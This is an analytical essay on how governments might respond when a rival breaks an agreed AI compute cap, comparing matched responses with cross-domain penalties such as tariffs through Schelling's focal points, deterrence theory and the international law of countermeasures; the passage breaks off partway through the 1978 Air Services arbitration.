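# Matched responses as signals of limited intent in AI disputes

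## What a response to a broken AI limit has to tell the other side

Governments that agree to limit a weapon or technology must also decide how to respond when one of them breaks the limit. They can respond in kind, by breaking the same limit themselves, or punish the offender in another area, such as trade. Arms control has long involved this choice, and it now comes up in AI governance because some researchers want the United States and China to cap the development of advanced AI. How well a response works depends partly on how much it hurts, but also on whether the punished state can work out what the punishment is for and how to make it stop.

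In a hypothetical case, State A and State B have each accepted a compute cap, which limits the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions or multiplications, that anyone on their territory may use to train a single AI model. A's intelligence service concludes that a laboratory in B has trained a model with about twice the permitted amount. B's government has said nothing. A's cabinet is considering whether to train its own model at twice the cap and announce that it has done so, or to put a 25 per cent tariff on cars from B.

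Suppose A could respond with either a tariff or a larger training run, and both would harm B about equally. B's officials could explain the tariff in ways that have nothing to do with AI, since A's carmakers have wanted protection for years and A has an election in the autumn. The training run would have fewer alternative explanations, though one is serious. A may have wanted the bigger model anyway and welcomed the excuse to build it.

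A's training run would be a matched response (also called a response in kind, or like for like), which repeats the kind of act it punishes. If B had withheld data about its chips, A could match that by withholding the same data about its own. The car tariff is a cross-domain penalty, a punishment in a different field from the breach. Some measures fit neither term well. If A stopped selling AI chips to B, it would be acting within the field of AI but not repeating B's breach, which was a training run over the cap. "Matched" describes only the kind of act, not its size. If A answered a run at twice the cap with one at twenty times the cap, the response would be matched but far out of proportion.

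Legibility is how reliably the other side can infer from a response what the responder is punishing, how far the punishment goes and what would end it. It comes in degrees, and it depends on the reader as well as on the response. A has four messages to get across:

- This is a punishment.
- It is for that act.
- It goes this far.
- It ends if you do this.

B can miss any one of these messages and still understand the others. If B thinks A would have imposed the tariff anyway, it has no reason to change its conduct. Or B may understand that A is retaliating but mistake the reason. For example, if B also turned away A's inspectors that year, it might think the tariff is a response to that. It would then readmit the inspectors, keep the model that A is actually retaliating over, and not understand why the tariff stays.

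If A's response doesn't show how far A means to go, B has to prepare for worse, and its preparations, such as stockpiling chips or hurrying through a second large run, may look to A like new breaches. A run at exactly twice the cap at least gives B a natural guess about where A will stop, and such guesses are central to an argument drawn from the economist Thomas Schelling. A training run has no equivalent of setting a tariff at 25 per cent rather than 15 or 40.

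A tariff may offer a clearer way to end the dispute than a matching training run. A can lift the tariff the day after B complies, provided B knows what A counts as compliance. A training run is hard to undo. Once A has the model, it can promise not to train more like it, or it can delete the model, but B would want proof of the deletion. So a response may identify the offence very clearly and still leave B unsure how the dispute is supposed to end.

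B may understand A's terms and still not go back under the cap. Suppose, using made-up figures, that staying above the cap is worth $10 billion a year to B, that the tariff costs B $15 billion a year, and that B believes with probability *p* that A would lift the tariff if B complied. Complying would save B an average of 15*p* billion dollars a year and lose it $10 billion. If B cares only about the average, it complies when *p* is above two thirds, so its choice depends on how clearly A has conveyed its terms. If the tariff cost B only $8 billion a year, B would stay above the cap even if it were certain of A's terms (*p* = 1), because complying would save it $8 billion and lose it $10 billion.

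A target can also comply without understanding the response. B might close the laboratory because the tariff has emptied its treasury, without learning that the laboratory was the reason for the tariff. Whether the target complies is therefore weak evidence of whether it understood. A record of what its officials thought the response meant would be better evidence, but governments seldom publish such records at the time.

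### What an AI limit might regulate

Governments could limit AI development at several points: the computation that goes into a training run, the size and location of chip clusters, the reports that developers owe before they start, and the access that inspectors get. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put all of these into one draft treaty, published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers fear that AI far more capable than humans would lead to human extinction. The draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building such a system. It is a proposal, and its authors write that the political will for it does not yet exist. Its main thresholds are these:

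| Activity | Threshold | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Training run | Above 10²² and up to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, monitoring, and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training run | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Post-training (further training of an existing model) | Above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Chip cluster | Above the capacity of 16 H100 chips | Only in declared facilities open to inspection |

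The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The ban on training starts slightly below the amount of computation developers were already using that year. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure partly because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation each year. They ask readers to treat their numbers as guesses.

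The reporting duties are heavy. Before a training run above 10²² FLOP, a government would have to give the coalition's technical body the training code, access to the training data and an estimate of the total computation. It would also have to file a register of its chip clusters within 120 days of the treaty taking effect and update it at least every 90 days.

The limits on chips and on training interlock. By the draft's estimate, sixteen H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. A state that wanted to cross the upper limit secretly and soon would therefore need either a large undeclared cluster or a declared one whose use it had misreported. A single forbidden run would thus probably involve several other violations. A state that retaliates over the run may seem to be retaliating over the reporting violations, so it is harder to show which act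 the response is for than a single numerical cap would suggest.

The draft leans away from matching as a way to enforce the treaty. If someone is working towards superintelligence despite the treaty, coalition members would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could go on to disrupt the project. The underlying fear is that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, in which case answering one forbidden run with another would add to the danger. Someone who wants a cap mainly to keep two rivals level would have less reason to object to a matched run, so the choice of response depends in part on the purpose of the cap.

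### Clear, partial and disputed breaches

How much a response has to explain also depends on how clear the breach is. A breach is clear when both sides agree that it happened, who did it and that it broke the rules. If B, under the MIRI draft, sends the inspectors home and announces a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, A hardly needs to explain what it is responding to.

A partial breach breaks a limit in only some respects or by a small margin. B might report a run in advance, admit the inspectors and estimate the total at 9 × 10²³ FLOP, but the run might then go on longer than planned and finish at 1.1 × 10²⁴. B would have followed every rule about openness but exceeded the ceiling by a tenth. Under the draft, any development that goes over its training limits without authorisation counts as an attempt to create superintelligence, whatever the margin. This strict rule may be sensible if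 the danger is as great as the MIRI researchers believe, but it doesn't help A choose a response that B would recognise as fitting a small overrun.

In a disputed breach, the accused side denies that the breach happened, denies responsibility for it, claims that the act was lawful, or does not know about the breach. Suppose A intercepts messages suggesting that a registered data centre in B has trained a model over the cap. B answers that the chips there were only running existing models for customers, which the draft allows. A cannot publish the messages without revealing how it got them. The opening case, with its intelligence finding and its silent government, could easily become a disputed breach too.

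The same data centre could also cause a dispute about responsibility, since a company may have trained the model without B's government knowing. The draft makes each government answerable for everyone in its jurisdiction and requires it to halt and report any forbidden run it discovers. But A's spies may discover the run first, and B's ministers may then learn of the breach and A's retaliation in the same week.

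A dispute over whether a training run was lawful could depend on how its operations are counted. Scher and colleagues argue that numerical caps prevent quarrels over the meaning of vaguer language, and they are largely right, but a cap still needs a counting rule. Developers can train models with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which makes each operation faster. Suppose the run in B used 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 8-bit format. If B counts each as half of a 16-bit operation, it gets 7.5 × 10²³ and believes it has complied. The draft applies the cap to the higher of the raw count and the 16-bit equivalent, so the run exceeds it. Without such a rule, A and B could disagree in good faith.

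Rules of that kind define what counts as a breach, but to know what happened inside a particular building, each side needs to see much of what the other is doing. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, reach a similar conclusion about states that hold back each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. They doubt that such a standoff would stay stable unless rivals could see each other's projects clearly. They think visibility is probably high now, because frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

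The categories can overlap. B might admit to a small overrun but deny a large one. The two sides then agree on the small overrun and dispute the rest.

### What the United States and China have agreed

No limit of this kind binds the United States and China. As of late November 2026, neither government had announced a cap on training compute, chip clusters or anything else in AI development. They had agreed in September to a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify.

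After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not say what these would contain or give a timetable, KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported.

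If China or the United States accused the other of breaking their understanding on military AI, the breach would almost certainly be disputed, because there is no agreed text to consult and no known way to check the facts. A tariff would be an especially unclear response. The countries' trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, and if it lapsed, either government could attribute a new tariff to the trade dispute alone. For now, any account of how states would respond to a broken AI limit has to rely on draft treaties, hypothetical cases and evidence from other fields.

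One argument, drawn from Schelling, is that a matched response to a broken AI limit is the easiest to read, because the act points to the offence and suggests where the retaliation will stop. Defenders of cross-domain penalties reply that a tariff or a sanction can be just as clear if the government imposing it says what it is for and what would lift it. Sceptics of both argue that a disputed breach makes any response hard to read, since a state will not easily recognise a punishment for something it believes it did not do.

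## The case for answering in kind

The argument for matching begins with people who want to cooperate but cannot talk to each other. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, gave an informal sample of people some puzzles in which they had to make the same choice as a partner without communicating. Any answer was correct if the partner gave it too. These were some of the results:

| Puzzle | Most common answer | People who gave it |
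|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads | 36 of 42 |
| Tick one of sixteen squares | Upper left corner | 24 of 41 |
| Divide $100 into two piles | $50 and $50 | 36 of 41 |
| Name an amount of money | $1,000,000 | 12 of 41 |
| Find each other on a map | The bridge | 7 of 8 |

He also asked people where and when they would go to meet somebody in New York City on a known date, with no agreed place or hour. More than half (he gives no exact count) chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost all of them chose noon.

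Two people drawn at random from those who answered the first puzzle would have matched about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if they had tossed coins. With the sixteen squares, a random pair would both have ticked the upper left corner about a third of the time, while two people ticking squares at random would match one time in sixteen.

Schelling called such an option a focal point. Each person expects the other to choose it, and expects the other to expect the same. It has to be salient, meaning that it stands out, and it helps if it is unique, but it need not be the best or fairest option. When people chose a meeting place on a map with one house and many crossroads, the eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each went to a different one.

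The samples are small, and Schelling called them unscientific. He also noted that people may have chosen Grand Central because he had asked in New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains to New York arrive there. What stands out depends on who is choosing, so the results show that people can coordinate without communicating, but not how often two governments would, especially governments with less in common than a few dozen people in one university town.

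### From partners to adversaries

Rival states want different things, so Schelling changed the puzzles to give the players a reason to disagree. In one, A and B had to choose the same side of a coin to win anything, but heads paid $3 to A and $2 to B, and tails paid the reverse. Sixteen of the 22 people playing A chose heads, as did 15 of the 22 playing B, even though heads paid them less. Schelling thought the players did substantially better than chance, but that seems overstated. A randomly paired A and B would have matched 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if both had tossed coins.

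A more conspicuous option, a river, worked better. Schelling asked people to imagine commanding one of two armies that both wanted territory but also wanted to avoid a clash, and to draw the line their troops would occupy. Well over half on each side drew it along the river. Among those who didn't, 55 of the 56 possible pairings failed.

The player who does worse at a focal point may still accept it, because the two cannot expect to agree on anything else. Schelling thought something similar happens when adversaries can talk. Each would usually concede a little more rather than have no deal, and each knows this about the other, so a negotiator needs a reason to stop at one point rather than the next. Someone who has demanded 60 per cent can retreat to 50 and hold there, but if he retreats to 49, the other side will expect him to keep going. The players in the puzzles could not communicate,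 so the extension to open bargaining is an analogy. Schelling supported it with everyday evidence, such as how often negotiators split the difference.

Extra information can weaken a focal point. Schelling asked pairs of players with incomes of $100 and $150 to divide a $25 tax without talking. Most divided it in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most split it equally instead. A forbidden training run would probably be accompanied by other violations, which could similarly make it less obvious what response would match it.

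Schelling concluded that an unspoken limit between countries at war has to differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. One of his examples is poison gas, which the armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War did not use against each other. "No gas" is a simple rule, while "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and against whom. A rule allowing gas only against soldiers, or only for the defending side, might have made sense, but neither army could assume that the other had thought of the same rule. A failed first attempt to coordinate might also have ended all restraint.

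Schelling then applied the point to retaliation and came close to making the case for matching. An attack in one place suggests an area to which both sides might confine the fighting. If the retaliator picks its own method and place instead, the victim will find it harder to tell what limits the retaliator intends, and so harder to respect them when it hits back. But Schelling added that limits are doubly hard to find if the retaliator cannot tolerate the limit implied by the aggressor's own act. The MIRI researchers would face this problem, because answering a training run with a matching one would imply that runs of that size are acceptable.

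### Punishments that resemble the offence

Schelling made the case for answering in kind in the fourth chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) quotes his example of a farm dog that kills a chicken and has to wear the dead bird around its neck. Spanking the dog in the living room could make it just as uncomfortable, but Schelling thought that wearing the chicken communicates more, because the punishment fits the crime "not only in scope and intensity but in symbols and association".

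He saw the same habit in diplomacy. If the Soviet Union restricted the travel of American diplomats, he wrote, Washington would first think of tightening the restrictions on Soviet diplomats, not of retaliating over fisheries or commerce. He called this a tendency to keep things "in the same currency". The metaphor also suggests a way to decide how large a response should be. If Moscow closed two cities to American diplomats, Washington could close two cities to Soviet diplomats.

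A dog is an awkward stand-in for a state. Delmar, in *The Big Fist*, a hostile review of the book, objected that Schelling's comparisons treat only the larger states as human and make North Vietnam the dog that has killed a chicken. The comparison also has a practical problem, because a state, unlike a dog, can deny the charge and retaliate in kind.

Schelling's account of reprisals helps explain how a matched response can include an offer to stop. He wrote that a reprisal is something the punishing side had been holding back, and could have continued to hold back if the other side had kept the bargain. Suppose State A and State B both stay under a compute cap until B breaks it. If A responds with a training run over the cap, A had plainly been holding that back because of the cap, and B can guess that A would hold back again if B did. A may also have been holding back a tariff on B's cars,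 but B had no reason to connect A's low tariffs with the cap.

Schelling thought states should sometimes depart from matching an adversary's actions. A government may want to shock its adversary or show that it will no longer be predictable, and breaking a pattern does this well because both sides know the pattern. In late 1964, for example, Syrian artillery that had often fired on Israeli military outposts fired on civilians. Israel had previously returned ground fire, but this time it used aircraft to silence the guns. Schelling had heard that the Israelis thought a serious break from routine by Syria deserved one by Israel.

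This admission weakens the case for matching, because the other side can sometimes interpret an unmatched response. B might correctly infer from a tariff on B's cars that A considers the breach too serious to treat as a quarrel about AI alone. B would then know that A was angry but would still have to guess how far A would go.

### Retaliation as a symbol

Ron Gurantz, who researches national security at the US Army War College, has developed Schelling's remarks into a more explicit theory. In *Symbolic Communication and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (2024), he argued that retaliation in kind is essentially a symbolic act. The other side can recognise it as retaliation because it resembles the original attack or is related to it in some other way. His earlier article, *Terrestrial Responses to Space Aggression* (2023), listed much the same messages that A has to get across to B in the opening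 case.

Gurantz's clearest examples come from Korea. In 2022 North Korea launched eight missiles into the sea east of the peninsula, and South Korea and the United States responded by launching eight into the same waters. When North Korea flew drones across the border, South Korea flew drones into the North. Gurantz thinks the resemblance made the purpose of these responses clear and ruled out coincidence. Matching the number of missiles probably helped, since launching thirty would have looked like an escalation. But he cites no evidence of how North Korean leaders understood either response, so the examples are stronger evidence of the allies' intent than of whether the message got through.

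Gurantz also uses a case in which the response did not copy the offence. In June 1993 the United States fired missiles at the headquarters of Iraq's intelligence service in Baghdad, after a foiled plot to assassinate former President George H. W. Bush. The evidence pointed to a group the service had allegedly hired. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained the choice of building by calling it the "closest thing to the provocation". Gurantz writes that the strike probably did little to reduce Iraq's capacity for future operations, and that striking other targets could have imposed the same punishment. He concludes that the building's value as a target was symbolic.

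In the Baghdad strike, the United States answered an assassination plot by using a very different weapon against the organisation it held responsible, so the strike was not a matched response in the strict sense. The case therefore supports only the weaker claim that a response should have an obvious connection to the offence. By that standard, instead of starting a training run of its own, A could impose sanctions on the laboratory that broke the cap or stop selling AI chips to B. B could probably connect either measure to the forbidden run.

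On this theory, a response with no obvious connection to the attack should do worse. Gurantz imagines the United States answering an attack on a satellite by striking a naval base or a railway bridge. He predicts that the enemy would think the Americans were preparing for further military action, pursuing some unrelated tactical aim or doing gratuitous harm. The enemy might then feel compelled to hit back or defend itself, although the United States wanted it to stop. Gurantz doubts that an explanation would solve the problem, but defenders of cross-domain penalties disagree. A's car tariff could raise the same suspicion.

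Gurantz discusses some exceptions. When Iraq attacked Kurdish forces in 1996, the United States could not reach the area because its allies would not let it use their bases, so it struck air defences in southern Iraq instead. The American commander said that responding quickly mattered more than the effects of the weapons. Gurantz adds that the United States already had a habit of punishing with limited air strikes, which surely helped. Even so, the French government objected that the targets had nothing to do with the provocation.

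Timing and precedent can therefore partly substitute for resemblance. Gurantz thinks the United States has used economic sanctions so often that other countries recognise them as one of its standard punishments. If he is right, China would recognise an American sanction for an AI breach as a punishment more easily than it would a novel penalty, though it would still have to work out which of its acts the sanction was for.

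Gurantz does not recommend answering attacks in space with attacks in space. The United States depends on satellites more than any other country does, so even an enemy that understood a matched response perfectly might gladly lose some of its own satellites in exchange for destroying American ones. Destroying satellites also leaves debris that endangers other satellites.

### When a response in kind keeps a conflict limited

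Schelling and Gurantz rely mostly on examples. Kilgour and Zagare (2007), in *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, used a mathematical model to ask when a conflict stays small. The model has two players, Challenger and Defender:

1. Challenger decides whether to start a conflict.
2. If it does, Defender can concede, respond in kind or escalate.
3. After a response in kind, Challenger can leave things there or escalate.
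4. If Challenger escalates, Defender can give way or escalate too, which means all-out conflict.

"In kind" has a looser meaning here than in the rest of the debate. Defender resists without crossing the next major threshold, but it need not copy what Challenger did. Kilgour and Zagare's examples include the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962, a response to Soviet missiles on the island.

In the model, limited conflict never happens if each player knows the other's preferences. Challenger either leaves Defender alone or starts a conflict in which Defender concedes at once. Limited conflict is most likely when Challenger wrongly expects Defender not to resist. When Defender responds in kind, Challenger concludes that Defender would probably fight at the next level too, so it decides not to escalate.

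In the paper's illustrative payoffs, a Challenger that would rather fight an all-out conflict than back down gets 40 from a limited conflict, 45 if it escalates and Defender gives way, and 25 from all-out conflict. If it thinks the probability that Defender would escalate in turn is *q*, escalating is worth 45 − 20*q* on average, which is more than 40 only when *q* is below one quarter. So to deter this Challenger from escalating, the response in kind has to leave it thinking that there is at least a one in four chance of all-out conflict if it goes further.

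Challenger must also have had some hope that Defender would concede, or it would not have started the conflict. Challenger gets 60 from leaving Defender alone and 100 if Defender concedes. If it believes with probability *r* that Defender will respond in kind, and it does not plan to escalate after that, starting a conflict is worth 100 − 60*r*, which is more than 60 only when *r* is below two thirds.

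The result does not guarantee a limited conflict. Whenever the model allows a pattern of rational behaviour that can produce a limited conflict, it also allows another that rules out limited conflict, and the model does not determine which pattern the players will follow.

The model also supports the case for matching only indirectly. Challenger learns from the response how determined Defender is, but never has to work out which act Defender is punishing, because there is only one. A tariff on cars could in principle show the same determination. Defender must stay below a recognised threshold and seem willing to cross it later. In an AI dispute, A would need a more serious measure in reserve, such as sabotage, and B would have to believe that A might use it.

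### The argument as five premises

If A answers B's breach of an AI limit by doing the same thing to the same extent, the case for matching needs five premises:

1. Both sides know what B did. Schelling leaves this unstated. The players in most of his puzzles see the same options, and his passage on retaliation assumes that both armies know where the attack took place. Kilgour and Zagare do state a version of it: they define a threshold as a barrier about which both sides have complete and accurate information on whether anyone has crossed it.

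2. B's act has a unit that both sides recognise. Schelling says something close to this when he argues that unspoken limits must rest on differences in kind. He was writing about the limits themselves, though, and a matched response also needs a way to measure the offence. Missiles come in whole numbers. Computation is closer to a continuous quantity, and A may have only a rough estimate of how much B used.

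3. Resemblance shows purpose. Schelling states this with the dog and the chicken, and Gurantz builds his theory on it.

4. Equality marks a stopping place. Schelling supplies most of the parts. He observed that people gravitate towards equal shares, that someone making a concession needs an obvious place to stop, and that a punishment should fit the crime in scope. The further step, that an equal response shows where retaliation will end, is an inference from his work. It is more convincing for eight missiles than for a training run, because Schelling also thought that adversaries recognise differences in kind more easily than differences in quantity. If B trained a model at twice the cap and A replied with one at 2.3 times, B could take the difference for a measurement error or for the start of a race.

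5. A gains nothing else from the act. Schelling does not state this premise either, though he knew that responses can have mixed motives. He distinguished responses meant to punish from responses to a changed military situation, such as China's entry into the Korean War, which he thought was mainly an attempt to stop the Americans from conquering all of Korea. He also noted that a government may use an earlier event as an excuse for an unrelated venture, but he was describing governments that break the pattern. A government can use a matched response as an excuse too. South Korea gained little from firing missiles into the sea, whereas a state that trains a model over the cap has the model afterwards.

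## The case for penalties in other domains, explained in words

Defenders of cross-domain penalties point to advantages such as this one: if State A answers State B's forbidden training run with a tariff on cars, A does not end up with a forbidden model of its own. They argue that hurting the offender and explaining why are separate jobs, which the case for matching treats as one. In their view, a government should pick the penalty that works best and is least likely to escalate the dispute, then explain it by giving notice, following a practice that others recognise or using a legal procedure. Requiring the penalty to resemble the offence leaves the government with fewer options, and those may be bad ones.

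### Choosing a penalty for what it does

In *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, the political scientists Lindsay and Gartzke (2016) define cross-domain deterrence as using threats of one type to discourage behaviour of another type, such as threatening sanctions in response to a cyber attack. They treat it as the general case and deterrence with threats of the same type as a special case. Theorists concentrated on the special case during the Cold War because they wanted to know how nuclear weapons could prevent nuclear war. States had used cross-domain threats long before then. For example, Sparta and Athens tried to deter each other, Sparta with its army and Athens with its navy.

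Lindsay and Gartzke distinguish "winning", which is getting one's way even if it takes a fight, from "warning", which is making one's interests and intentions clear enough to avoid a fight. Aircraft are very effective against an army in open country, but they can fly home, so sending them is a weak sign that a government would fight. Ground troops are a more believable sign because they are slow to leave. Cyber weapons are useful for winning but poor for warning, because a government that reveals how it broke into a network helps the owner repair it.

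A state could therefore answer a hack with a hack and convey almost nothing. The other side can't recognize that a response matches the original act unless it notices the response. A would have the same problem if it answered a secret training run with another secret training run.

Matching also lets the offender choose how the conflict is fought. Lindsay and Gartzke (2020), in *Politics by many other means*, compare the choice of military means to a duel, in which a skilled swordsman would presumably prefer swords to pistols. Manzo (2012), in *Deterrence and Escalation in Cross-domain Operations*, sees this logic in China's interest in attacking satellites and computer networks. Such attacks would move a conflict away from the air and sea, where American forces are stronger, to places where American defences are weak, and the United States would have to fight there if it always answered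 in kind.

In 2010 the Pentagon brought together academics and industry experts to discuss cross-domain deterrence. According to Lindsay and Gartzke, the discussions highlighted a danger with new capabilities. If states have no record of using them and no common norms about them, one side's attempt to calm a crisis may provoke the other into striking first. A defender of cross-domain penalties therefore has to explain where the record and the norms will come from.

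### Why matching works badly in space

Attacks on satellites are the best example for this position. Even Gurantz, whose theory favours responses that resemble the attack, would look for responses on the ground, because the United States depends on satellites and destroying them creates debris. Manzo adds that a response that looks equal can be weaker than the attack. If China destroyed an American satellite and Chinese forces relied less on satellites than American forces did, destroying a Chinese satellite in return would do less harm than the original attack.

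A matched response in space could also be hard to interpret. Gurantz notes that a country with poor equipment for tracking objects in orbit would recognise that the Americans were retaliating, but might be unable to tell a limited attack from an unlimited one.

One compromise is to strike the ground stations that control the other side's satellites. Gurantz considers this probably the best response on Earth for now, since an enemy would see the connection. But an enemy that cares little about its satellites will care little about its ground stations too. The strike would also hit the enemy's territory and might kill people, whereas "satellites don't have mothers", as American officers like to say. Gurantz concludes that responses on Earth may have to remain non-lethal, which points towards measures such as sanctions and cyber attacks.

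Manzo would judge a response by its effects, wherever they occur. In his example, an adversary destroys American reconnaissance satellites, and the United States attacks the adversary's air defences so that reconnaissance aircraft can fly over its territory instead. By Manzo's standard the response is proportionate, because it restores the reconnaissance the United States lost. He admits that the adversary might still see it as an arbitrary attack on its homeland. His remedy is a rough shared understanding of which responses are normal and which are escalation. In 2012 he thought that no such understanding existed for space and cyberspace, even within the US government.

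He also concedes in a note that countries would probably agree more easily on whether a symmetrical response was proportionate. A response in another domain is hardest to judge because the two sides need a standard for comparing unlike things. A compute cap would raise the same difficulty. To set a car tariff by effects, A would have to estimate what the extra computation was worth to B, and B would probably dispute the estimate.

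In the National Security Strategy of 2017 and the National Space Policy of 2020, the United States promised to respond to attacks in space "at a time, place, manner, and domain of our choosing". Gurantz suspects that the wording was vague because the government had not decided what it would do. The wording may help to deter an attack, since an attacker can't prepare for one particular reply, but it doesn't explain the reply when it comes. If an American penalty could take any form at any time, a rival could suspect that almost any unfriendly American act was the penalty. The United States therefore needs to make a second statement, after the breach, that identifies the penalty and the offence.

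### Whether anyone would believe the explanation

Gurantz doubts that such a statement would work. He argues that an action conveys some message whatever the actor says about it, and that a later explanation looks like an excuse. His example is the United States shooting down one of its own satellites in February 2008, just over a year after China had destroyed a defunct satellite of its own in a test. The American government said that its satellite was out of control and that the operation was a safety measure, not a response to China. Russia, China and experts on space security interpreted it as a response anyway.

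Gurantz draws two conclusions. The first is that the American act in 2008 looked like retaliation, and listeners believed that over the officials' denial. The second, which matters for tariffs, is that listeners could also disbelieve a government that says it is retaliating if its response looks unrelated. The 2008 case supports the first conclusion but does not test the second. Listeners had good reason to distrust the American denial, since a government sending China a message might well have preferred to deny it. They have less reason to distrust a government that announces a penalty, because it is admitting to a hostile act and inviting an answer.

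It is also unclear whether the American explanation deserved to be believed. If safety was the real reason, an honest explanation failed, which would be a serious problem for anyone who relies on explanations. If the Americans were partly answering China, the audience was right to doubt them, and only a misleading explanation failed. Gurantz himself says that the United States may have been counting on the operation to send a message. The explanation came before the missile was launched, since he cites an article from 15 February, some days earlier, about experts scoffing at it. Explaining in advance evidently didn't convince them, so the case can't show that lateness was the problem.

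The shoot-down shows that an explanation can fail when appearances strongly contradict it. A tariff poses a different problem because it fits several explanations. Lindsay and Gartzke call a statement "cheap talk" if a liar would make it as readily as an honest speaker. "This tariff is for the training run" is cheap talk, because a government that only wanted to protect its carmakers would happily say it too.

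A promise to lift the tariff once B complies is more informative because, if B did comply, a protectionist government would have to give up a tariff it wanted to keep or break its word in public. The promise is even more informative if A makes it before imposing the tariff and writes the condition into law. B would still have to worry that A might change the condition later or had picked one that B could never meet.

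Gurantz allows that a state can teach others to connect two things that do not resemble each other. He describes three methods:

- **Precedent.** The state responds in the same way so often that others learn what it means, as he thinks has happened with American sanctions and air strikes.
- **Agreement.** States write the connection into a treaty.
- **A long public campaign.** The state repeats the connection in declarations, exercises and ceremonies until others accept it.

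The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" led people to group nuclear, chemical and biological weapons together, although they work differently and do different amounts of damage. Gurantz thinks this may have helped the United States make a threat before the 1991 Gulf War, when it promised "the strongest possible response" to the use of chemical or biological weapons, which many took to mean a nuclear response.

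He is not optimistic about doing the same for satellites. Setting a precedent would mean escalating first, he thinks an agreement has no chance, and an opponent would have every incentive to reject the new category or pretend not to understand it. His doubts about agreement apply less to a compute cap, because states that had negotiated one would already be writing a treaty and could add a list of penalties to it.

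### How law connects a penalty to an offence

In international law, a countermeasure is an act that would normally break a state's obligations to another state, but that the law permits as a temporary response to the other state's earlier wrong. The main rules are in the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in August 2001. The articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly took note of them that December, according to an editor's note to the Commission's *Report on the work of its fifty-third session* (2001).

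The rules correspond closely to the four messages that A has to get across:

| What B needs to know | What the Articles require of A |
|---|---|
| This is a response to a wrong | Notify B of the decision to take countermeasures, and offer to negotiate |
| It is for that act | First call on B to stop the wrongful act and repair the harm |
| It goes this far | Keep the measure commensurate with the injury, taking into account how serious the wrong was and what rights are at stake |
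| It ends if you do this | Stop as soon as B has met its obligations |

None of these requirements depends on A's response resembling B's breach. A may skip the notice only for urgent measures to preserve its rights, such as a temporary freeze on assets that B could otherwise withdraw within hours. In its commentary on the rules, the International Law Commission (2001) describes countermeasures as a way to induce compliance, not to punish. They must therefore be reversible as far as possible, so that the two states can go back to keeping their promises. They may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.

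A tariff fits the rule on reversibility better than a matched training run does, because the run leaves A with a model. Under the commentary, countermeasures should not create new situations that cannot be reversed no matter what the offender does. If A refused to delete the model, B could reasonably argue that A had created such a situation.

The Commission considered requiring an injured state to respond by suspending the same obligation that was breached, or a closely related one, and decided against it. The injured state may be unable to respond in kind, and some wrongs are so bad that nobody should copy them. The Commission warns in its commentary that such a rule would reward states for outrages their victims were unwilling to commit. The rule would also leave a country without an advanced AI industry unable to respond to a forbidden training run. But the Commission adds that a countermeasure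 is more likely to be necessary and proportionate if it concerns the same obligation or a closely related one.

A related response can still go too far. When Hungary refused to complete a joint project on the Danube, Czechoslovakia diverted the river. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that Hungary had broken the agreement, but that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource.

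The law has two limits that matter for AI. First, a state takes countermeasures at its own risk, so if A is wrong about B's breach, A may itself have broken the law. Second, the rules cover only acts that would otherwise be unlawful. If A had never promised B low tariffs on cars, the new tariff would be retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act, and the Articles would not oblige A to give notice or say when the tariff would end. A could follow the procedure anyway. Governments sometimes adopt the legal language in arms control, as the United States did in 2023 for its measures under New START, a nuclear treaty with Russia.

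### The Air Services award

Much of the procedure goes back to a 1978 dispute over changing planes. Pan American World Airways (Pan Am) wanted to resume flights from the American West Coast to Paris through London, where passengers would move from a Boeing 747 to a smaller 727. France refused, arguing that its 1946 aviation agreement with the United States did not allow a change of plane in a third country. Pan Am flew anyway, and on 3 May French police surrounded its plane at Orly Airport and told the captain to return to London without letting the passengers off.

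The award in the United Nations' *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978) describes an American response that came in stages. On 4 May the United States proposed binding arbitration. On 9 May its aviation regulator ordered two French airlines to file their schedules, and on 13 May France accepted arbitration in principle but objected to that order. On 31 May the regulator issued a second order, which would stop Air France's three weekly flights between Los Angeles and Paris, via Montreal, as long as France kept Pan Am's service out.

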